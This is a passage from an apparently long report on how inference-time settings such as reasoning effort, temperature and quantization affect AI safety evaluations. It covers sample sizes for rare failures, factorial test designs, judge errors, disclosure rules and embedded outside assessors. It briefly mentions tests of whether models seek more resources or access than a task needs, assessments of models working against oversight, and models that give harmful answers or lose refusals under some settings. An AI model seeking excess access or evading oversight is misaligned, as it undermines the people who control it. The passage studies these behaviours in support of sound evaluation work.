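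For dangerous capabilities, the worst case is usually a large token budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that current models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Both the institute and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommend reporting a curve of results against compute. For refusals and honesty, either end of the range could be worse, so a tester needs results from both.

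When a tester searches for the worst configuration, the failure rate measured for it tends to be too high. Suppose that 40 configurations all have a true failure rate of 1%, and a tester collects 1,000 independent responses from each. The worst-looking configuration will show a rate of about 1.7% on average, just by chance. The tester can correct for this by running that configuration again on new prompts and reporting the second result. The International Network gives similar advice for tuning a capability test, recommending that testers use 70% to 80% of the questions to choose the settings and keep the rest for the final score.

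### How many runs does a clean result need?

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) describes how medical researchers use this "rule of three" to report an upper limit on the probability of complications they haven't yet seen.

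| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 runs | Chance of no failures in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 74.1% |

Seeing no failures in 300 runs is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change a tester's estimate of the failure rate. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of a common set of harmful requests. If the tester initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 runs without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to about 43%. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common harms but far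 too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The 3/n limit applies to one configuration at a time. To get a limit that holds in all 40 at once with 95% confidence, evaluators can use a simple correction and divide the 5% allowance for error by 40. This raises the limit to about 6.7/n, so 1,000 clean runs in every configuration would rule out failure rates above 0.67%, instead of 0.3%.

### More prompts or more samples?

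This arithmetic assumes independent runs, but ten samples of one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence about other prompts. If a model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest, a tester who draws ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts learns no more from the 10,000 responses than from one response per prompt. If the tester sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%, not 0.03%.

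Most models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. With N prompts, m samples per prompt and a correlation of ρ between two responses to the same prompt, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent responses when estimating an average. With 1,000 prompts, ten samples each and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1,800. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives "clustered" standard errors, which allow for this kind of overlap. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, they can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. With ten samples per prompt, the largest possible factor is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

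How much the overlap matters depends on what the tester wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Taking more samples per prompt improves the estimate for the test itself, but it improves the estimate for the wider population only up to a limit, after which the tester needs more prompts. Most claims about a product's safety are about the wider population.

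Repeated sampling is still the only direct way to find prompts on which a model fails occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them, Qwen to 63.9% and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge usually makes this error less often, but people would need to read the flagged answers to be sure.

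Researchers disagree about which temperatures need the most samples. Larsen, who was looking for the model's usual response, recommends more samples at higher temperatures. Broadwater (2026) does the opposite in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, taking 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Broadwater reasons that occasional failures appear sooner when outputs vary more.

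Whichever plan a tester follows, unequal sample counts make one common statistic misleading: the share of prompts that produce at least one failure. If a model fails on 2% of its responses to a prompt at every temperature, a tester who takes 100 samples at a low temperature and 20 at a high one has an 87% chance of seeing a failure at the low temperature but only a 33% chance at the high one. The low temperature would then seem more dangerous just because the tester sampled it more. The expected share of all responses that fail doesn't depend on the number of samples.

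A small pilot can show how strongly responses to the same prompt agree, and therefore how to divide the budget. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a pilot and a clear baseline for its capability experiments. The institute's researchers also record negative results, which would be especially useful for settings, because a setting that made no difference in several careful tests is a good candidate to leave out of the next one.

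### Use the same prompts in every configuration

Some prompts are harder than others, so comparing two configurations is more precise if both use the same prompts. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts at high effort and on 120 of 1,000 at low effort. If the two sets of prompts are different, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance.

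Now suppose both levels used the same prompts, and 95 failed at both levels, 5 only at high effort and 25 only at low effort. The 95 shared failures cancel out. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error falls to about 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Kaplan's test compares answers to the same questions in this way, and treats each question and its rewordings as one piece of evidence. As a check that other testers could easily copy, every model answers all the questions twice under identical conditions, so the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model versions, the number expected by chance.

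A comparison that finds no difference should also state how large a difference it could have missed. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points when the Qwen model reasoned, but only 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, because the answers varied more. On 35 harmful requests without rewordings, the limit was 11 to 23 points. A developer who ran a test that small and reported "no significant change in refusals" could have missed a very large change.

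### From 40 configurations to nine

A model with five effort levels, four temperatures and two system prompts has 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 configurations. Testing each one on 1,000 prompts, with ten samples per prompt, requires 400,000 responses, and high-effort responses may cost many times as much as low-effort ones.

Evaluators can save money by starting from the default and changing one setting at a time. This takes one run at the default, four at other effort levels, three at other temperatures and one with the other system prompt, or nine configurations and 90,000 responses in total. Because the test never changes two settings together, it cannot detect interactions between them.

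*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines an interaction as the difference between a combination's effect and the sum of its separate effects. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time by default, 2% at low effort and 3% without its safety prompt. Adding the two increases would give a 4% failure rate with both changes. If the true rate is 12%, the interaction is 8 percentage points, and a tester who changed one setting at a time would miss it. Such interactions are plausible. Higher effort helped GPT-oss-120b much more with long texts than with short ones, so the effect of the effort setting can depend on the length of a customer's documents.

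A better use of nine configurations is to test the extremes in combination. The lowest and highest effort, the lowest and highest temperature, and the two system prompts give eight configurations. The default is the ninth, assuming it lies in the middle.

| Plan | Configurations | Responses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 40 | 400,000 | Problems between the tested temperatures |
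| One setting at a time | 9 | 90,000 | All interactions |
| Extremes plus the default | 9 | 90,000 | Problems at other middle values |

It helps to test the default value of each setting as well as the extremes, partly because most people use the default. Failures also don't always rise or fall steadily along a setting, so the extremes alone can miss the worst results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged statements about climate science, for example, its accuracy was lowest at an intermediate reasoning budget.

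### Screening designs

Even if an evaluation tests only the extreme values of each setting, the number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. Five settings with two values each make 32 combinations, and ten make 1,024. Screening designs, which statisticians call fractional factorial designs, test a carefully chosen subset of these combinations.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five optional changes to the way small models are built and trained. The same design would work for effort, temperature, system prompt, numerical precision and number of attempts. The tester labels the two values of each setting −1 and +1, and runs only the combinations that satisfy

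$$x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 x_5 = +1$$

Once four settings are fixed, this rule determines the fifth, which leaves 16 of the 32 combinations. Each setting is at +1 in eight of them and at −1 in the other eight. To estimate a setting's effect, the tester subtracts the average result at −1 from the average result at +1. The other four settings don't bias this estimate, because each is at +1 in half of the combinations in both groups. The tester can estimate the effect of each pair of settings in a similar way.

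Leaving out half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Because the product is always +1, x₁ always equals x₂x₃x₄x₅, so the data can't separate the effect of setting 1 from an interaction among the other four. Similarly, the interaction of any two settings is mixed with the interaction of the remaining three. Statisticians call this aliasing. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a design like this, called resolution V, keeps the effects of single settings and pairs separate from one another. The estimates are reliable if interactions among three or more settings are small. This is often a reasonable assumption, but it may not hold.

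Testing even fewer combinations is riskier. With only three settings, the same rule would leave four combinations, and the effect of effort could not be separated from the interaction between temperature and system prompt, so a tester could blame the wrong setting.

Screening can even require fewer responses than changing one setting at a time, because every configuration helps to estimate every effect. With five settings, the one-at-a-time plan needs six configurations. At 10,000 responses each, that is 60,000 responses, and each effect is estimated by comparing 10,000 responses with another 10,000. The screening design has 16 configurations, with eight on each side of every comparison, so it can compare the same numbers with only 1,250 responses per configuration, or 20,000 in total. This calculation treats responses as independent, so the 1,250 should come from as many different prompts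 as possible.

Settings with more than two values need larger designs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied eight parts of a system that looks up documents before answering, some with up to four options. Its 167 configurations were enough to estimate every individual effect and all 28 pairwise interactions, although some pairwise estimates were imprecise because few configurations contained the combination.

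These designs are good for finding out which settings matter, but poor for proving that a model is safe. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 32 of 64 ways of giving feedback to medical staff and aimed to pick the leading candidates for a later trial. A safety test should also use screening to choose which configurations to test further. The later test matters even more when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 responses, 1,250 responses per configuration will contain about one failure, which is too few to compare configurations. A tester could screen with a graded score or a more common kind of failure, then run the configuration that looks worst several thousand times.

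### Check what actually ran

Models often don't do the amount of reasoning requested, so a test of five effort levels may cover only two or three distinct amounts. Testers should therefore log the number of reasoning tokens used in every response, as Kraishan did, and analyze results by that number as well as by the requested level.

The International Network also recommends recording the temperature, sampling rule, effort level, hosting provider and model version, and keeping full logs of inputs and outputs. It suggests comparing early results with published scores to catch a badly configured service before the main test.

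Testers should count empty and cut-off answers separately. A model that reaches its token cap while reasoning and never answers has done no harm, but it hasn't refused either. If the judge labels these cases as refusals, a tight token cap will look like a safety improvement.

### Check the judge at each extreme

When harmful responses are rare, an automated judge's false positives can greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 109 responses, giving a raw rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. People can read the 109 flagged responses and remove the false positives.

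Missed failures are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of unflagged responses. A tester can estimate what fraction of failures the judge misses by giving it a separate set of answers that people have labeled harmful. If the judge catches only half of them, n runs with no flagged failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6/n, not 3/n.

The International Network recommends comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges. In Kaplan's study, the judge scored 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Kaplan's judge agreed with two reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, though one reviewer was an AI assistant and the human labeled only 20 replies.

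Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect for comparisons, since errors that affect both sides equally cancel out. This argument is more convincing for comparing two versions of a model than for comparing two settings. Lower effort can make answers shorter and a high temperature can make them incoherent, and a judge may make different errors on such answers. The human check should therefore include responses from each extreme configuration as well as the default.

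### When to test again

UK AISI lists significant changes to a system after release among its reasons for testing again. Its examples include model updates, new tools, longer context windows and outside discoveries that bring out new abilities. A new default effort level isn't among the examples, but the same logic applies whenever a change could alter the behavior of many users' models at once. For inference-time settings, reasonable triggers are:

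- a new default for effort, temperature, sampling rule or output cap
- a new model version on which the same effort level produces a different amount of reasoning
- a switch to lower numerical precision or approximate speculative decoding
- a new option that customers can select
- a change to the system prompt, which can interact with all of these

A retest can be smaller than the original evaluation. Kaplan's questions about resource-seeking required only 360 responses per configuration (30 questions, six wordings and two samples). A developer could run a set of that size before every change, then investigate further if the results differed. The developer should also rerun the old configuration alongside the new one, because Kaplan's results for an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points from one server to another.

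Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), adds a useful check for changes in serving. It includes exact speculative decoding, which in theory leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so any measured difference points to a mistake in the experiment. On Qwen2.5-7B, approximate speculative decoding and one 4-bit format kept output quality within the chosen margin, while a 3-bit format and two early-exit methods did not. These results cover only output quality, so a safety version would need its own prompts and margin.

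### If full coverage costs too much

Developers can reasonably object that they can't test every combination of settings for every model they release. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators lack a method for deciding how much evaluation is justified.

Permitting fewer settings is the least expensive remedy. Fixing the temperature and system prompt reduces the full test from 400,000 responses to 50,000. A developer who can't afford to test a setting has a weak case for offering it in products where failures are dangerous.

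A developer who wants to keep all the options can test in two stages. In the first, the developer runs the extremes and the default on 1,000 prompts with three samples each, which takes 27,000 responses. In the second, the developer runs the default and the worst-looking configuration once on each of 3,000 new prompts, which takes another 6,000. The total of 33,000 is about a twelfth of the full grid. If the worst-looking configuration produces no failures on the new prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.1%. This plan could still miss a problem at an untested middle value, or a failure too rare to show up in the first stage.

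Testing before release can't provide strong evidence about failures much rarer than that with a realistic number of runs. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure in a single configuration. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce about ten failures daily, so monitoring after release could find what testing missed. Monitoring could also show which settings people use, which is needed to calculate the average failure rate.

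Monitoring is a limited safeguard because it finds failures only after they have reached someone, and only if the monitor recognizes them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't monitor it on other companies' servers, so monitoring is left to whoever runs it.

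## What should developers disclose about settings?

People who run a model need to know its weaknesses to watch for them, and which settings a developer's safety results cover to make use of those results. Few rules require developers to publish this information. The EU's rules come closest, but most of the detail goes to a regulator rather than the public.

### What the rules say

| Rules | Do the reporting duties name inference settings? | What calls for a new report | Who must report |
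|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Inference compute, but not temperature or sampling | Reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds | Developers of the most advanced models who signed the Code |
| California's SB 53 | No | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The company that trained the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | No | The same as in California | The company that trained the model |
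| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Nothing, because it bans deception and requires no reports | Nobody, though the ban covers most businesses |

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act give developers general duties to document their models, evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Neither article mentions temperature or reasoning effort. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to companies whose models fall under Article 55. The chapter's drafters expect there to be 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes that a model falls under Article 55 if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the computation spent answering requests doesn't affect the presumption.

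Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories must send to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. Several of the duties bear on settings:

- The report gives all relevant evaluation results and explains how scores compare "across the evaluation settings". It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
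- The company provides the system prompt and describes the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would stop holding.
- The company updates the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that case. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, such as through an "increase in inference compute".
- Each update includes a changelog with a version number and a date, and the AI Office gets access within five business days.

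The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than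 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A rise in false statements would normally fall far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the act's transparency reports as identical to California's. The report contents listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* don't include settings either. The act does give New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

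Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which doesn't mention AI, bans unfair or deceptive practices. The commission usually considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Developers, hosting providers and software companies all have to meet this standard, but banks are exempt and answer to other regulators.

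### Would a new default require a new report?

None of these texts mentions changed defaults, so whether developers must disclose them is a matter of interpretation. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. The EU Code's example of a relevant change is an increase in inference compute, but a cut could still count as a material change in the model's propensities, which in the Code include a tendency to hallucinate. It would require an update only if it gave the company reason to doubt its case that systemic risks were acceptable. The four systemic risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Slightly worse results from a coding tool probably wouldn't require an update, but one should be required if a model starts to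 help with disguised weapons requests at low effort.

Raising the default again fits the Code's example better, but it probably wouldn't require an update either if the developer had already tested dangerous capabilities at maximum effort.

When a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the company has to finish the update before it releases the change. A company could also argue that this deadline doesn't apply to a new default, because a new default changes no weights and therefore isn't a change to the model. That argument is harder to make under the Code, because its glossary treats the same model with different tools or safeguards as different versions, and its list of risk sources covers "model configurations".

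In the two state laws, "substantially modified version" most naturally means a model that has been trained further. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. New York's regulator might be able to clarify it for its own state, for example by including any change to a default setting that alters the results of a risk assessment. A developer could object that such a rule goes beyond the statute.

If a hosting provider or business customer makes the change, usually nobody has to report it. Both state laws put the duty on the company that trained the model. Under the EU Code, a developer may have to update the report when other companies materially change how they use its model, but only once it becomes aware of the change. By contrast, the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits developers to inform companies that want to build on their models.

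Deception law could cover more of these cases, since it depends on what a company told its customers. Lowering a default isn't deceptive in itself, but a provider that advertised full-precision weights and served a 4-bit version would have a weaker legal defense. So might a developer that promoted a low-effort product with a refusal rate measured at high effort.

### The configuration beside every result

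The law therefore leaves most of the choice to developers. The simplest thing they could do is print the configuration next to each safety result. An invented example shows how little space this takes:

> The model gave safe responses to 98.9% of 1,000 harmful requests. It ran at medium effort (median 640 reasoning tokens) and generated one response per prompt, with temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, an output cap of 16,000 tokens, the standard app prompt, and external filters turned off.

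The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends that testers record most of these details. Some developers also publish them for capability tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared company reports with the EU Code and found adjustments to test-time compute, including flexible token limits and pass@5 scores, in tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. Developers often publish fewer of these details with results on refusals and honesty.

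Disclosing these settings takes little extra work because the test software needs their values to run, and signatories to the EU Code must already give the AI Office much of the same information. Developers may object more to losing a convenient average, such as Anthropic's combined refusal figure for Claude Opus 5 on malicious computer tasks. Separate figures with reasoning on and off would have shown whether customers who turned it off got the same protection as those who left it on.

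### The range tested, including the gaps

Readers can't tell from a list of tested configurations which settings customers can choose. A developer could add a sentence such as "Customers can choose from five effort levels, and our refusal tests cover medium and high." Readers would then know that the refusal tests didn't cover the other three.

OpenAI followed part of this norm when it published results for its always-on agents at time budgets from four minutes to a year. Developers could also disclose this information under the EU Code (Samwald et al.), which requires signatories to describe foreseeable conditions under which a safety case might fail. An untested setting is arguably such a condition, though the passage doesn't mention untested settings.

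This norm would be especially useful for quantized models, which in Kadadekar's experiments sometimes lost refusals while their text quality held up. A label reading "tested for text quality, not for refusals" would have warned a company not to assume that the original model's refusal tests still applied, though it wouldn't have revealed the loss.

Disclosing which settings were not tested can embarrass a developer and may create legal risk if something later goes wrong at one of them. Some developers would respond by testing more and others by offering fewer settings, and either would be an improvement for products in which failures are dangerous. A worse response would be to run ten prompts at each level and call the whole range tested, so the disclosure also needs to include the number of prompts and samples.

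### A dated log of changed defaults

Anthropic publishes release notes for its API and a changelog for Claude Code. The EU Code's dated changelog is narrower, because it records only changes to the Model Report. A log designed for safety would record every change to default effort, temperature, sampling rule, output cap or numerical precision. It would also record when an effort level starts to mean a different amount of reasoning, because customers can't see that from the level's name.

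Outside analysis is much easier when developers disclose the date of a settings change. For example, a company might log how often its coding agent edits a file without reading it first. If the company knows the date of a change, it can make a single comparison of the sessions before and after, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect is the usual 2.8 standard errors. If the change could have happened on any of 60 days, the company has to divide its 5% allowance for false alarms across 60 comparisons. That raises the smallest detectable difference to about 4.2 standard errors, so the company would need about 2.2 times as many sessions to detect the same change. This correction is somewhat too strict, since comparisons for neighboring dates use nearly the same data, but knowing the date still helps a lot.

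In the Claude Code case, a single log of all three changes could have kept users from blaming everything on lower effort. Users who had already set effort to maximum would have seen another possible cause, the deletion of old reasoning on March 26. The log couldn't have included the bug in that change, because Anthropic didn't know about it yet.

Keeping the log takes little extra work, since a company needs the same information to investigate its own faults. But the log needs a threshold for what to include, because readers will miss important entries if it lists every reworded line of a system prompt.

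### What each response actually used

A service could return a short record with each response, listing the effort level, temperature and sampling rule it applied, the number of reasoning tokens used, and whether the output hit its cap. Anthropic already returns the token count. The other details would mainly help when a request passes through several companies, any of which can change a setting.

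In Kraishan's experiment on cognitive biases, the requested limits had little effect on the amount of reasoning, but this was visible only in the token counts. A customer who looked only at the request would have believed that the settings had worked. A record that listed a setting as "not applied" would also let OpenRouter customers who send a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 know that it isn't used.

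The record adds a few dozen bytes to a response. Getting every intermediary to pass it along is harder, as is getting the product team to show it to users in a form they can understand.

The company that writes the record could get it wrong or falsify it, so customers would still need statistical checks such as model equality testing. A low token count also doesn't prove that the model did little thinking, since GPT-6 Astra could solve many competition math problems without writing any reasoning.

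### Experiments on users

Product teams often try a change on some of their users first. If the change is to reasoning effort, two people with the same product and the same visible settings may get different behavior. Suppose 5% of users get lower effort, which raises some kind of failure from 1% of tasks to 8%. The overall rate rises only to

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 8\% = 1.35\%$$

The people in the small group see eight times as many failures, while nearly everyone they ask reports nothing unusual.

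No law in the table specifically requires notice of such experiments, and no major developer seems to have publicly committed to giving it. The case for notice is an inference from how these changes work. Anthropic has promised trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make its models less intelligent. These precautions are sensible, but different users will have different configurations for a time as a result.

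Telling users in advance that their responses use a lower effort setting could spoil the experiment, because some would look for faults and find them. A company can avoid most of this problem by announcing that it runs experiments on effort, attaching a neutral code to each affected response, and publishing the codes' meanings after the experiment ends. Users can quote the code when they report a fault. For agents that can delete files or spend money, a company should also let customers opt out beforehand, because disclosing the experiment afterwards doesn't undo those actions.

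The Claude Code changes were product releases, not experiments, but they caused the same confusion because they reached different users at different times. If responses had included codes, the company could have sorted complaints by configuration and might have found the deletion bug sooner.

### Attackers, competitors and overloaded readers

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute or training.

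When customers can choose a setting, publishing refusal rates does little to help someone who wants the model to refuse less. They can already find the weakest of five effort levels by sending the same 100 requests at each. A published rate would save them the small expense of those 500 requests, but it wouldn't show which requests the model answered. Customers who want to avoid that level benefit more, because few of them would run the test themselves.

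The objection is stronger when a test finds a severe failure, such as help with a biological weapon, that occurs mainly at one setting. Publishing the result before fixing the problem could show attackers which setting to use. The developer can disable the setting first and publish afterwards. Under the EU Code's rules on outside evaluators, a company can hold back a finding for at most 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. Developers could apply the same limit to their own findings.

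Developers have a stronger trade-secret case for withholding some settings than others. Competitors can already read a model's effort levels in its documentation and count reasoning tokens on their own bills, but batch sizes, hardware and draft models could reveal what it costs a company to serve a model. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive information from their reports, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Often a company could protect the detail and still answer the safety question. For example, it could state that it serves the model at the same numerical precision as in its safety tests, without naming the precision.

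Listing a dozen settings beside every number would make a system card hard to read, and a customer choosing an effort level needs only a few of them. Developers can print the effort level, number of samples and safeguards beside each result and put the other settings in a machine-readable file. Most people will never open the file, but researchers can use it to find mismatched settings and report them.

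### Confidential access for outside assessors

If information is too sensitive to publish, developers can give it to an assessor who checks it and reports a conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in autumn 2026.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Bearing on inference-time settings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Broad enough to include product defaults |
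| Transluce at OpenAI | Scope and quality of internal alignment tests | Could check which settings the tests cover |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against oversight in training, tests and internal use | Could compare effort levels in tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run, and monitoring | Little about customers' settings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Little about customers' settings |

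The last column is an inference from the announced subjects, since none of them explicitly includes the settings of products on sale.

Anthropic's arrangement is the broader one. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

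OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a set of pilots. The one most relevant to settings is Transluce's. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. A natural question is which effort levels those tests used. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

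The reason for a new default may exist only in somebody's memory or in a chat message, so the terms on which outside evaluators talk to staff could matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavorable.

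Critics consider this too restrictive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access is very narrow: only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Both are right, so now is a good time to make settings part of any standards that are developed.

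Confidential access can make an assessment hard for others to verify, even when the assessor is free to criticize. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based partly on private data. It explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, while METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the basis for redactions in METR's related report on AI research at Anthropic. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White's letter to the committee acknowledges that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

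Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so an outside auditor has little to audit. Settings are a good place to start, because a claim like "this test ran at medium effort with ten samples per prompt" is either true or false. Norms for public and confidential disclosure depend on each other. An assessor with access to the logs can check a published configuration, but if the company hasn't published one, the assessor has to decide what the company meant and the public has to trust that decision.

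A workable approach is for developers to publish everything that a customer can select or receive by default, and to give assessors confidential access to the rest. Assessors could then check what share of requests runs at each setting, how the company serves the model, and whether its public log of changes is complete, none of which outsiders can examine. They could weight the developer's results at each setting by its share of requests to calculate an average failure rate for actual use, and publish that average without revealing how much traffic the company handles.

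Evaluators also need enough time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design and analysis, along with enough computing power to repeat runs. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra to test the model's conduct. The two periods aren't directly comparable, since evaluators can do some preparation before they get the model, but three days leave little time to compare effort levels.

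The announced arrangements don't cover the other companies in the chain. A METR researcher at Anthropic may be able to see how Anthropic serves Claude, but a software company that sets its own effort level and output cap has no such assessor. A record attached to each response would often be the only way for the company's customers to learn which settings were in use.
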